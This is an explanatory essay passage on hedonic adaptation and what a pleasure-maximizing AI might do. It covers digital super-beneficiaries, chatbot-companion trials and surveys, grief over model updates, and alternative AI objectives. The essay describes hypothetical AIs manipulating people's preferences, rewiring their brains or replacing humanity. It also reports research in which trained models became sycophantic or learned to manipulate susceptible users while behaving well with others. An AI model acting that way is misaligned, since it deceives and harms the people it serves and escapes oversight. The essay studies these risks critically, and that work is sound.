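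Even a reversible change might be permanent in practice. Pearce expects "no going back", because anyone who tried the new state would choose to keep it. That choice would be weak evidence that the change was good for them, because the new state would affect their judgement. A person in a manic episode may want to stay in it for the same reason. As a safeguard, people could decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as lost friendships or worse decisions, and let someone who had not undergone the change check the results.

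Some people also fear that if they were made permanently happy, they would no longer be the same person. Pearce answers that few lottery players worry that a large prize would make them someone else, even though it would greatly change their lives. But a new set point would directly change a person's temperament, which winning money usually doesn't.

### Minds that cost less to please

An AI could avoid many of these difficulties by creating new minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. Designers could reduce boredom and tolerance so that intense pleasures last. Doing the same for people might require brain surgery or finely adjusted drugs, and a radical change might destroy their identity.

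Digital minds might also be able to feel more intense pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers could in principle create pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

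Shulman and Bostrom also give a hypothetical example in which the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. If the person's pleasure averages +2 and each digital mind's is +10, the digital minds produce 600 times as much pleasure from the same energy.

Stopping human adaptation would not close this gap. A person who felt +10 at every moment would still produce only 1/120 as much pleasure as the digital minds. Adaptation makes people less attractive to a pleasure-maximizing AI, but in this example most of their disadvantage comes from the resources needed to keep them alive.

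Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. But this speed would add little to the total experience an AI could produce with its hardware. Running a mind twice as fast would take roughly twice as much hardware, at least at moderate speeds, and an AI could get about the same total by using that hardware to run two minds at the original speed.

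*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that benefits more than any person could with a large number of minds that together outweigh humanity. The distinction could affect what humans owe to any particular digital mind, but it makes no difference to an AI that only adds up pleasure.

Such an AI would also have no reason to prefer minds of human size. It should make huge numbers of tiny minds if pleasure grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets larger, and a few enormous ones if pleasure grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

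"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should give all their resources to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish" once humans are no longer useful. The paper instead suggests a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 percent of resources, which could still make humanity extremely rich in a future with vastly more wealth. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. A pure maximizer would still take the last 0.01 percent, unless leaving it to humans helped it avoid a conflict or some other loss.

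An AI maximizing average pleasure would also avoid creating more humans if they would have less pleasure over their lives than the digital minds.

The AI Safety Book reports disagreement over whether it is right to create super-beneficiaries. Refusing to create them might privilege humans unjustifiably, but creating beings that could replace humans might violate human dignity. A pleasure-maximizing AI would ignore both concerns.

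### When would digital pleasure be pleasure?

This argument for replacing people fails if the digital minds feel nothing. For their states to count as felt pleasure, several things would have to be true:

- **A computer can support experience.** The AI Safety Book calls the relevant assumption substrate independence. It means that a mind could run on silicon or neurons and keep the properties that give rise to conscious experience.
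- **The experience can feel good or bad.** A being might see colors, for instance, without enjoying or disliking anything.
- **The designers have produced pleasure itself.** A program can receive high rewards, pursue something eagerly or report that it is happy without necessarily enjoying anything.
- **The pleasure survives without adaptation.** If feeling good depends on things going better than expected, a digital mind that always received what it expected might feel nothing in particular.

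Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Pearce doubted this in 1995, suggesting that feelings require special properties that carbon has and silicon robots probably lack. In the 2026 edition of *The Abolitionist Project*, he is more cautious and says that nobody knows whether current AI systems are conscious. If his earlier view is right, an AI that replaced everyone with digital minds would reduce total pleasure to zero.

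An AI that maximized expected pleasure might favor digital minds over people even if it thought those minds probably felt no pleasure. With the figures above, digital minds would feel 600 times as much pleasure as humans if they could feel pleasure at all. At a 1 percent chance that they could, their expected pleasure would still be 6 times as high. The AI would favor humans only if it put the chance below 1 in 600. The chance that digital minds would suffer would also count against creating them, and could reverse the result.

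The AI would have a strong reason to study consciousness before it acted, because a mistake could fill the world with machines that felt nothing. But its search for efficiency could make that mistake more likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious. An AI that trusted one of these theories would look for the system that met its definition with the fewest resources, and the theory might be wrong about that system.

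## What happens when present AI systems influence how people feel?

Present AI systems can affect people's moods by talking to them, though they can't implant electrodes or edit genes. Researchers can therefore measure whether the pleasure people get from a chatbot fades, and whether people still want to use the chatbot after the pleasure has faded.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this on British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They took Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, and made versions that encouraged users to form a relationship with them to varying degrees. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and told users more about itself over time. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

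To make these versions, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity while it processes text. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples that contrasted friendly replies with impersonal ones. Adding the full vector gives the friendliest version, subtracting it gives the coldest, and adding or subtracting half of it gives versions in between. Together with the unaltered model, this made five "doses" of friendliness. In simulated conversations, the steered model's tone stayed the same even when the user asked it to act like a close friend or like a tool, while the tone of models that were only instructed to be friendly often changed.

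In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose which version of the chatbot each person got, whether that person discussed their own emotional life or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

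The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference, friendly minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Little change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Lift from friendly versions shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness grew, faster with friendlier versions |
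| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Feeling declined, faster with friendlier versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

The friendly versions' lead in engagement shrank because people found the friendly versions less engaging by 0.17 points per session and the cold versions more engaging by 0.19 points per session. So only about half of the change was a pleasure wearing off. The rest was people getting used to a chatbot they had not liked much at first, which adaptation would also predict.

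The mood results come closer to measuring felt pleasure. People who discussed emotional topics recorded their mood just before and just after each conversation. The improvement in mood from talking to the friendly versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. With the cold versions it shrank by 0.04 points, which was not distinguishable from no change. At those rates, the friendly versions' advantage, which averaged only 2.5 points, would have shrunk by about 1.5 points over the 20 sessions.

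The growing sadness at parting is not worrying in itself. As Kirk and colleagues point out, excitement also fades in a good friendship while attachment deepens. But good friends usually come to feel better understood, whereas these participants felt less understood each week.

Using the friendly version for four weeks had no measurable effect on mental health compared with using the cold version. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the two versions, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny effect. Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

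The topic mattered slightly more. People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. But the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, and the policy group was somewhat better off. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, but it suggests that the emotional conversations were unhelpful rather than harmful.

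### Wanting more and liking less

An average trend can hide opposite changes in different people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. They used the change in how likeable and engaging the participant found the chatbot over the month as a measure of liking, and the change in how sad the participant felt when the week's conversations ended as a measure of wanting.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
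|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit, in a mild form, the pattern that addiction researchers describe. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version instead of policy with a cold one.

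One extra case in every 23 people is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 percent of people with a friendly version showed the pattern, compared with 21 percent of those with a cold one. Most of the 23 percent would therefore probably have shown it with either version.

The figure also doesn't mean that 23 percent of people became dependent. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count. Most of the average rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. People may also feel sad when something ends because they enjoyed it, so sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting.

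Two other results suggest that people's wish to continue was real. At the end of the trial, the researchers announced that they were shutting down the servers. Participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation. Friendly versions did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, but they made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in the future. A single friendly conversation had no clear effect on this a month later.

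### More warmth was not always better

Participants liked the moderately friendly version best, which used the steering vector at half strength. It also produced the most attachment and interest in future companionship. The friendliest version scored lower on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may enjoy some warmth from a chatbot but be put off when it gushes or claims to have had a childhood.

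Commercial systems were already fairly close to the most appealing dose of relationship-seeking. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another AI model rate the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point per year. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, on a scale where 0.5 was the most appealing dose and 1 was the maximum.

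The trial has several limits:

- **Participants earned a fixed wage to show up.** It can't show whether people would have kept using the chatbot on their own, or neglected other things for it.
- **The exposure was small.** Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes add up to at most 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some users of companion apps spend far longer.
- **Friendliness came with flattery.** Over a slightly wider range of doses, the model's rate of sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37 to 89 percent. Participants may have been responding to agreement as much as to warmth.
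- **The model was small and open.** Leading models were already far larger when the trial ran in spring 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.
- **Everyone talked to an AI.** The random comparisons are between versions of the chatbot, so they don't show how a month with any of them compares with a month without one.

### Why approval of single replies favors effects that fade

Companies usually finish training a language model by asking people which of two replies they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Raters often see a short exchange and never use the chatbot again.

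Suppose the company is choosing between two styles. One adds 8 points to a person's enjoyment in the first conversation, but the gain shrinks by a fifth with each later conversation. The other adds 5 points every time. A rater who sees one reply in each style would prefer the first, but over 20 conversations the first style adds about 40 points and the second adds 100.

Training of this kind doesn't reward pleasures for lasting, though it doesn't aim at ones that fade either. As a result, a style that concentrates its appeal at the start will beat one that spreads the same appeal over a year. The training also doesn't account for any attachment that builds up later.

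The trial gives an idea of how large the error can be. The friendly chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but their average lead was 7.4 points, so the first session overstated it by about half. The friendly versions were still ahead in the twentieth session, so a single rating would still have identified the more engaging chatbot, at least within a month. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have caught up after about 30 sessions, but adaptation tends to slow down, so they might never have caught up.

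Ratings from regular users should have less of this bias, because these users have already got used to the chatbot's manner. But such ratings exclude people who got bored and stopped using it.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem "alignment myopia" in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by researchers mostly at Google. People feel comfort and validation immediately, so they readily express them in ratings. Ratings are much weaker evidence of whether the same conversations help someone manage their emotions a year later. The review gathers other people's findings and does not test whether a different training method would give better results. It also does not attribute the risks it describes to training alone.

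Long-term ratings could also be unreliable. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system may gradually change a person's emotional responses while the new responses still feel like the person's own. Someone who has slowly stopped caring about their friends may not notice a loss to report. The argument is conceptual and has no new data, but it resembles the problem of people changing how they use a happiness scale, because in both cases the process an evaluator wants to measure also alters the answers.

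### What surveys of companion users show

People who choose an AI companion may differ from paid volunteers. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

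Only 11.8 percent said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore identified companionship use from people's stated reasons, their descriptions and the content of their chats. On all three measures, people who used chatbots more for companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used them equally intensively (regression coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27 respectively).

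More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data but not in the chat data, so the survey results don't suggest that chatbots are bad for all heavy users. The link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves, but only when the researchers identified companionship use by people's stated reason for using chatbots.

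People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. If chatbots could stand in for missing friends, the link between chatbot companionship and wellbeing should have been more positive for these people than for others. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this.

None of these results shows that AI companions make people unhappy, because unhappy people may be more likely to look for them. Stanford University (2026) overstated the evidence when it announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The wellbeing measure also combined life satisfaction and social support with positive and negative feelings, so it only partly measured felt pleasure.

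Following people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Lonelier people went on to use social chatbots more, and people who used them more went on to become lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that more chatbot use did not predict a later fall in people's sense of social connection. The researchers called their analysis exploratory. Something else, such as an illness that keeps a person at home, could also cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

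*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* combined an analysis of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, with interviews.

The interviews in this 2025 paper fit both sides of the argument. Users said their AI companions comforted them and let them rehearse social situations, but some users relied on the companions too much or withdrew from other people.

### Experiments on loneliness

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effect from existing differences between people who use one and people who don't. In the experiments that Moen describes, a brief chat with an AI companion relieved loneliness roughly as well as a conversation with a human did. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) notes that Replika users also report feeling less lonely and having fewer suicidal thoughts, though those reports don't come from experiments.

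The benefit is less clear after two weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Some texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with an AI companion that the researchers designed to be warm and supportive, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted with another person became less lonely than the journal writers.

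These results are compatible, because a conversation with a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is in general. A fellow student can also become a friend, and the friendship can keep bringing new experiences after the experiment ends.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

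Most of these people had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks rather than company. Without it, some asked other people for help, which led to more contact. The effect was small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. But the result suggests that an AI can affect people's feelings by changing whom they spend time with, even if every conversation with it is pleasant. Ratings of those conversations would not measure the harm from having less contact with other people.

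### Grief when a companion changes

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay from the app worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". Many users described heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The following month, the company let existing users restore the old version.

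De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In another survey, users expected to mourn the loss of their Replika more than that of any other technology they used. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher.

De Freitas and others published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both the Replika update and OpenAI's August 2025 replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering.

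| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The sudden change makes it likely that the updates caused the reaction. But people who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users, and an update may prompt the unhappiest of them to post. The researchers counted words such as "depressed" and did not assess anyone's health. Thirty days is also too short to show how long the grief lasted.

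Grief was only part of the anger over the loss of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from people who protested. About 27 percent showed emotional attachment, but the main cause of the protest was that OpenAI had switched users to the new model without giving them a choice.

Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory predicts that a long attachment may give little daily pleasure and still cause intense grief when it ends. The growing sadness in the four-week trial and the reactions to the updates fit this prediction, but no study has followed the same users from when they first enjoyed a companion to when they lost it.

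Such grief could also make a mediocre companion hard to replace. Suppose a companion adds 1 point of pleasure per week, a better one would add 3, and the switch would cause 50 points of grief. The extra pleasure would take 25 weeks to make up for the grief, so an AI would replace the old companion if it planned a year ahead but not if it planned only three months ahead.

### From chatbots to a powerful system

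These studies are better evidence of how people respond than of what a powerful AI could do. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot kept the same degree of friendliness for a month, whether or not the user was getting bored, and was not designed to maximize anyone's pleasure. A more capable system could detect the boredom and change its manner, much as an AI could rotate songs or desserts. The fading in the trial therefore doesn't set a limit on how much lasting pleasure conversation could give.

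The trial also can't show whether pleasure from acting on the brain, by implanting an electrode or changing a person's set point, would fade within a year. It tested friendly conversation, which changes part of a person's circumstances, and the average effect on mood was 2.5 points out of 100.

The evidence bears more directly on how developers might build a system to make people happy. They would have to train it on something they could measure, and ratings of single replies are plentiful and easy to collect. As with happiness reports, a system that aimed at felt pleasure would have a reason to look beyond these ratings, but one that aimed at first impressions might keep producing conversations that people enjoyed less but missed more. The studies therefore support worries about short-term proxies for pleasure more strongly than worries about pleasure as a goal.

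The results also give modest support to the worry that pursuing people's happiness changes what they want. Spending at most 3 hours and 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship and raised their belief that AI systems are truly conscious by about 5 points out of 100. An AI could use such shifts to make people more willing to accept digital minds as beings whose pleasure counts, whether or not those minds felt anything.

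It is harder to say how these effects would grow with an AI's abilities. People resisted the friendliest version and might also resist a powerful system that pushed too hard, but such a system would have no need to push that hard. The researchers found the most appealing level of friendliness with only five versions and a few thousand volunteers, and a capable system with millions of users could find the best level for each person.

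## Would a different goal avoid the problem?

A pleasure-maximizing AI would have reasons to interfere with people in three ways. It could reset their expectations so that ordinary events felt good again. If someone scored it on how people say they feel, it could change what they say. And it could rewire their brains so that pleasure lasted. None of the usual alternative goals removes all three incentives, though a goal that lists several goods, including autonomy, comes closest.

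| Goal | Reset expectations? | Change answers? | Rewire feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over a whole life | Yes | If scored on answers | Yes, more strongly |
| Relief of suffering first | Yes, while anyone suffers | If scored on answers | Yes, while anyone suffers |
| Life satisfaction | Yes, more strongly | Yes | Less |
| Satisfied preferences | Yes, so that people want less | If scored on answers | Yes, if this changes what people want |
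| A list of goods | Little | For goods measured by asking people | Little, unless pleasure can outweigh autonomy |

### Pleasure over a whole life

An AI that counted pleasure over a whole life would no longer overrate pleasures that start strong and fade. But it would gain more from slowing adaptation than an AI that planned over a shorter period. Suppose an operation that slows adaptation causes 100 units of distress and then adds 1 unit of pleasure a week. An AI that planned one year ahead would count a net loss of 48 units from the operation, while one that planned forty years ahead would count a net gain of 1,980.

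*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for an AI that can permanently switch a person from one state of mind to another. If the AI can get a higher average score after the switch than it ever could without switching, every optimal plan with a long enough horizon includes the switch.

A longer horizon helps in some cases. A video site that maximizes the next click will show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will account for the distrust in its recommendations that clickbait causes. This works because the harm eventually lowers the score. But if an AI rewired people to feel content, their later feelings might never lower its score.

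### Relief of suffering first

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested in 1945 that reducing suffering should take priority over increasing happiness. The finding that people adapt less to several kinds of loss than to gains supports this priority, since relief from a lasting misery should also last. An AI that aimed to reduce suffering could also stop once nobody suffered. It would have no reason to keep people far above their normal mood, which no one has yet shown to be possible for years at a time.

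However, an AI can end suffering without making anyone's life good. Suppose the feelings of a patient in chronic pain average −4, where 0 is neutral. Treating the cause would raise the average to +3, while a drug that numbs every feeling would bring it to 0 at a tenth of the cost. Both results are equally good under a goal that counts only suffering, so the AI would choose the drug because it is cheaper. It would also try to keep people's expectations low, because disappointment is a form of suffering.

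In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about minimizing suffering, and who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, would have a duty to do it. Making pleasure a second priority doesn't help, because preventing any remaining suffering would still come first. Giving suffering extra weight instead of absolute priority would avoid this result if most lives contain enough pleasure. But once suffering became rare, the AI would go back to maximizing pleasure.

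### Life satisfaction

Some improvements in circumstances, such as winning a large sum of money, raise life satisfaction for years. An AI that aimed to maximize life satisfaction would therefore have less reason to act on the brain's pleasure circuits, but more reason to change the standards by which people judge their lives.

Suppose a woman who hoped to become a concert pianist teaches piano instead, and rates her life 6 out of 10. An AI could help her to perform, which might take years and fail. Or it could gradually convince her that teaching had been her real ambition, after which she rates her life 8. Her new answer would be sincere. Her judgement of her life, which the AI is supposed to improve, would have changed, and not just her use of the scale.

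Such changes are sometimes good for people. A person who becomes disabled may find new things to care about and be better off for it. This case differs from the pianist's in how the change came about, which the score doesn't measure.

Life satisfaction also leaves out things that people don't think of when they judge their lives. An AI that maximized it might have concluded that the prefabricated houses in Latin America were a waste of money, even though the families still valued them.

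### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI could instead try to give people what they want. Many people want things other than pleasure, and if they don't want electrodes in their brains, an AI with this goal would have a reason not to implant them.

But an AI can change the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

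Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens by that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can then change both the world and the person evaluating it, so a designer has to choose which version of the person counts.

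In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals over five steps are:

| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 |
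| Bob's at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 0 |

The first row has the same form as a pleasure-maximizing goal, because it scores each moment by the person's reaction at the time. With any horizon longer than two steps, the AI scores highest by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which is closer to the last row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

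Using Bob's initial judgement gives the better result here, but it can also trap people. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him believing them and try to persuade him again if he changed his mind.

Serving someone's initial preferences can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step of his life at −10.

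Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Under one, the AI acts on the preferences a person would have developed without it, so it can't help people develop better ones. Under another, the AI may not affect preferences at all, which in most of their examples leaves it with nothing it can do.

They also propose a more flexible rule, under which an AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Relief from severe pain might pass this test, since it is hard to imagine a version of the patient who would object. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The rule would become stricter as AI systems became more capable, because a system that could produce almost any state of mind could also produce a version of the person who objected to almost any policy.

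Later experiments suggest that the problem can occur in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when those users made up only 2 percent of the total, and behaved well with the others.

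Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count. But a powerful AI might reshape someone's preferences more thoroughly than a friend giving advice can, so the human example may be less reassuring.

### A list of goods

The remaining alternative is to aim for several things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy. An electrode can't produce any of these, and they don't lose their value through adaptation. A friendship would count as much in its tenth year as in its first, even if each meeting gave less pleasure, so an AI wouldn't need to counteract the adaptation.

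Most such lists also include pleasure, so the AI's decision depends heavily on how it combines the items. Suppose a person has 5 out of 10 for each of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and autonomy, and rewiring the person against their will would raise pleasure to 10 and lower autonomy to 1. An AI that adds the scores would do the rewiring, because the total rises from 20 to 21, but one that multiplies them would not, because the product falls from 625 to 250.

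Multiplying protects autonomy better in this case, but the AI would still need to measure each item. If it counted friends by asking people how many they had, it could persuade them to call their acquaintances friends, and it might also count itself as a friend.

People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Anderson and colleagues mention Aristotle, who emphasized flourishing through virtuous action, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who emphasizes achieving one's full human potential. A hermit who is content alone might see little benefit in an AI that keeps arranging friendships. If autonomy is on the list, the hermit's refusal should get some weight, but the designers still have to decide how much.

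### Nozick's experience machine

A hedonist would say that knowledge and friendship matter only because of how they make people feel. The best-known argument against this comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them.

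Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. If people have good reason to refuse even though the machine would give them better experiences, something other than experience matters to how well their lives go.

One hedonist reply is that people may simply dislike large changes to their lives. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. In the plainest version of the story, only about half wanted to leave. When students were told that they were really prisoners, a large majority chose to stay. This is good evidence that attachment to one's present life explains part of the usual reaction. But many students chose to leave, some without knowing whether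 real life would be any better.

Another reply is that people may not choose what is good for them. Someone might refuse because they don't trust the operators, or because they feel they owe something to the outside world. Nozick tells readers to ignore some of these worries, but they may not be able to.

In a 2000 defense of hedonism, Matthew Silverstein argued that people care about reality because real friends and achievements are usually reliable sources of pleasure, so people come to want them for their own sake. Their reluctance to plug in would then be a useful habit that misleads them in an unusual case. However, explaining how people came to value something doesn't show that they are wrong to value it.

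The replies weaken the thought experiment but don't show that only experience matters. An AI unsure about hedonism would therefore have a reason not to put everyone in a machine, especially if it couldn't easily reverse the decision.

Nozick's machine gives people simulated circumstances, and they would presumably adapt to simulated triumphs as they do to real ones. To keep them very happy, the machine would have to rotate their pleasures, reset their expectations or act on their moods directly.

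### Does adaptation count against hedonism?

Hedonic adaptation mostly counts against careless ways of pursuing pleasure. Hedonism is a view about what makes a life go well, whereas adaptation affects which things produce pleasure and for how long. If people get used to sports cars, a hedonist has a reason to spend less on them.

Adaptation to bad conditions is a harder case for hedonists. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation, such as a beggar without hope or a wife dominated by her husband, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies. If they adapted completely, hedonism would imply that the deprivation no longer harmed them. A pleasure-maximizing AI would then have no reason to end it for their sake, unless they would feel better afterward.

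A hedonist can answer that people often don't adapt completely to serious misfortunes, and that a freer life would probably contain more pleasure. Both answers are empirical, and neither would hold if an AI could make the dominated wife adapt so completely that she felt as good as anyone else. Anyone who thinks she would still be badly off has a reason to reject hedonism itself.

The case also counts against the goals based on satisfaction and preferences, because people in her position may lower their standards and stop wanting what they can't have. Her situation would still count as bad on a list that includes autonomy.

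### A chatbot mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues make a more modest proposal for today's language models. They want companies to offer everyone at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. It would be for conversations about relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Companies would still use ordinary training for tasks such as coding, where users can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

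The proposal has three principles:

- **Change the objective.** Companies should reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal, as well as approval in the moment.
- **Let users choose the relationship.** A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks things through with them, and a "coach" challenges them.
- **Avoid paternalism.** The model should briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user should be able to overrule it.

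Suppose a user keeps asking a chatbot whether someone who hasn't replied to their messages is still interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true. But hearing this every week for months can keep the user from facing the situation, and nobody could detect that by rating a single reply.

Long-term outcomes are hard to learn from because they arrive late and have many causes. A user might have 200 conversations in a year and then report less regret than before. The company would have only that one number for working out which of thousands of replies helped, and the real cause might be a new job. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. In practice, training tends to rely on signals that are frequent and easy to get, such as engagement.

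Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, in order of increasing cost. The first comes from scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter.

A more demanding method is to train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 40 to 50 percent after a reply, that reply could immediately receive a reward of 0.1. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the total change in the prediction, so raising the prediction and then letting it fall back earns no net reward. This helps with the delay, but someone still has to decide what a good outcome is.

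The most expensive method compares whole conversations by their results, such as by preferring those that leave people with less regret. This measures something closer to the real aim, but it brings back Bob's problem. People judge whether they regret a decision after the chatbot has influenced them, so it could reduce regret by convincing them that their bad decisions were wise. Anderson and colleagues would explicitly limit manipulation and unjustified agreement, and would make truthfulness and agency separate targets. How well this worked would depend on whether the company could detect subtle manipulation.

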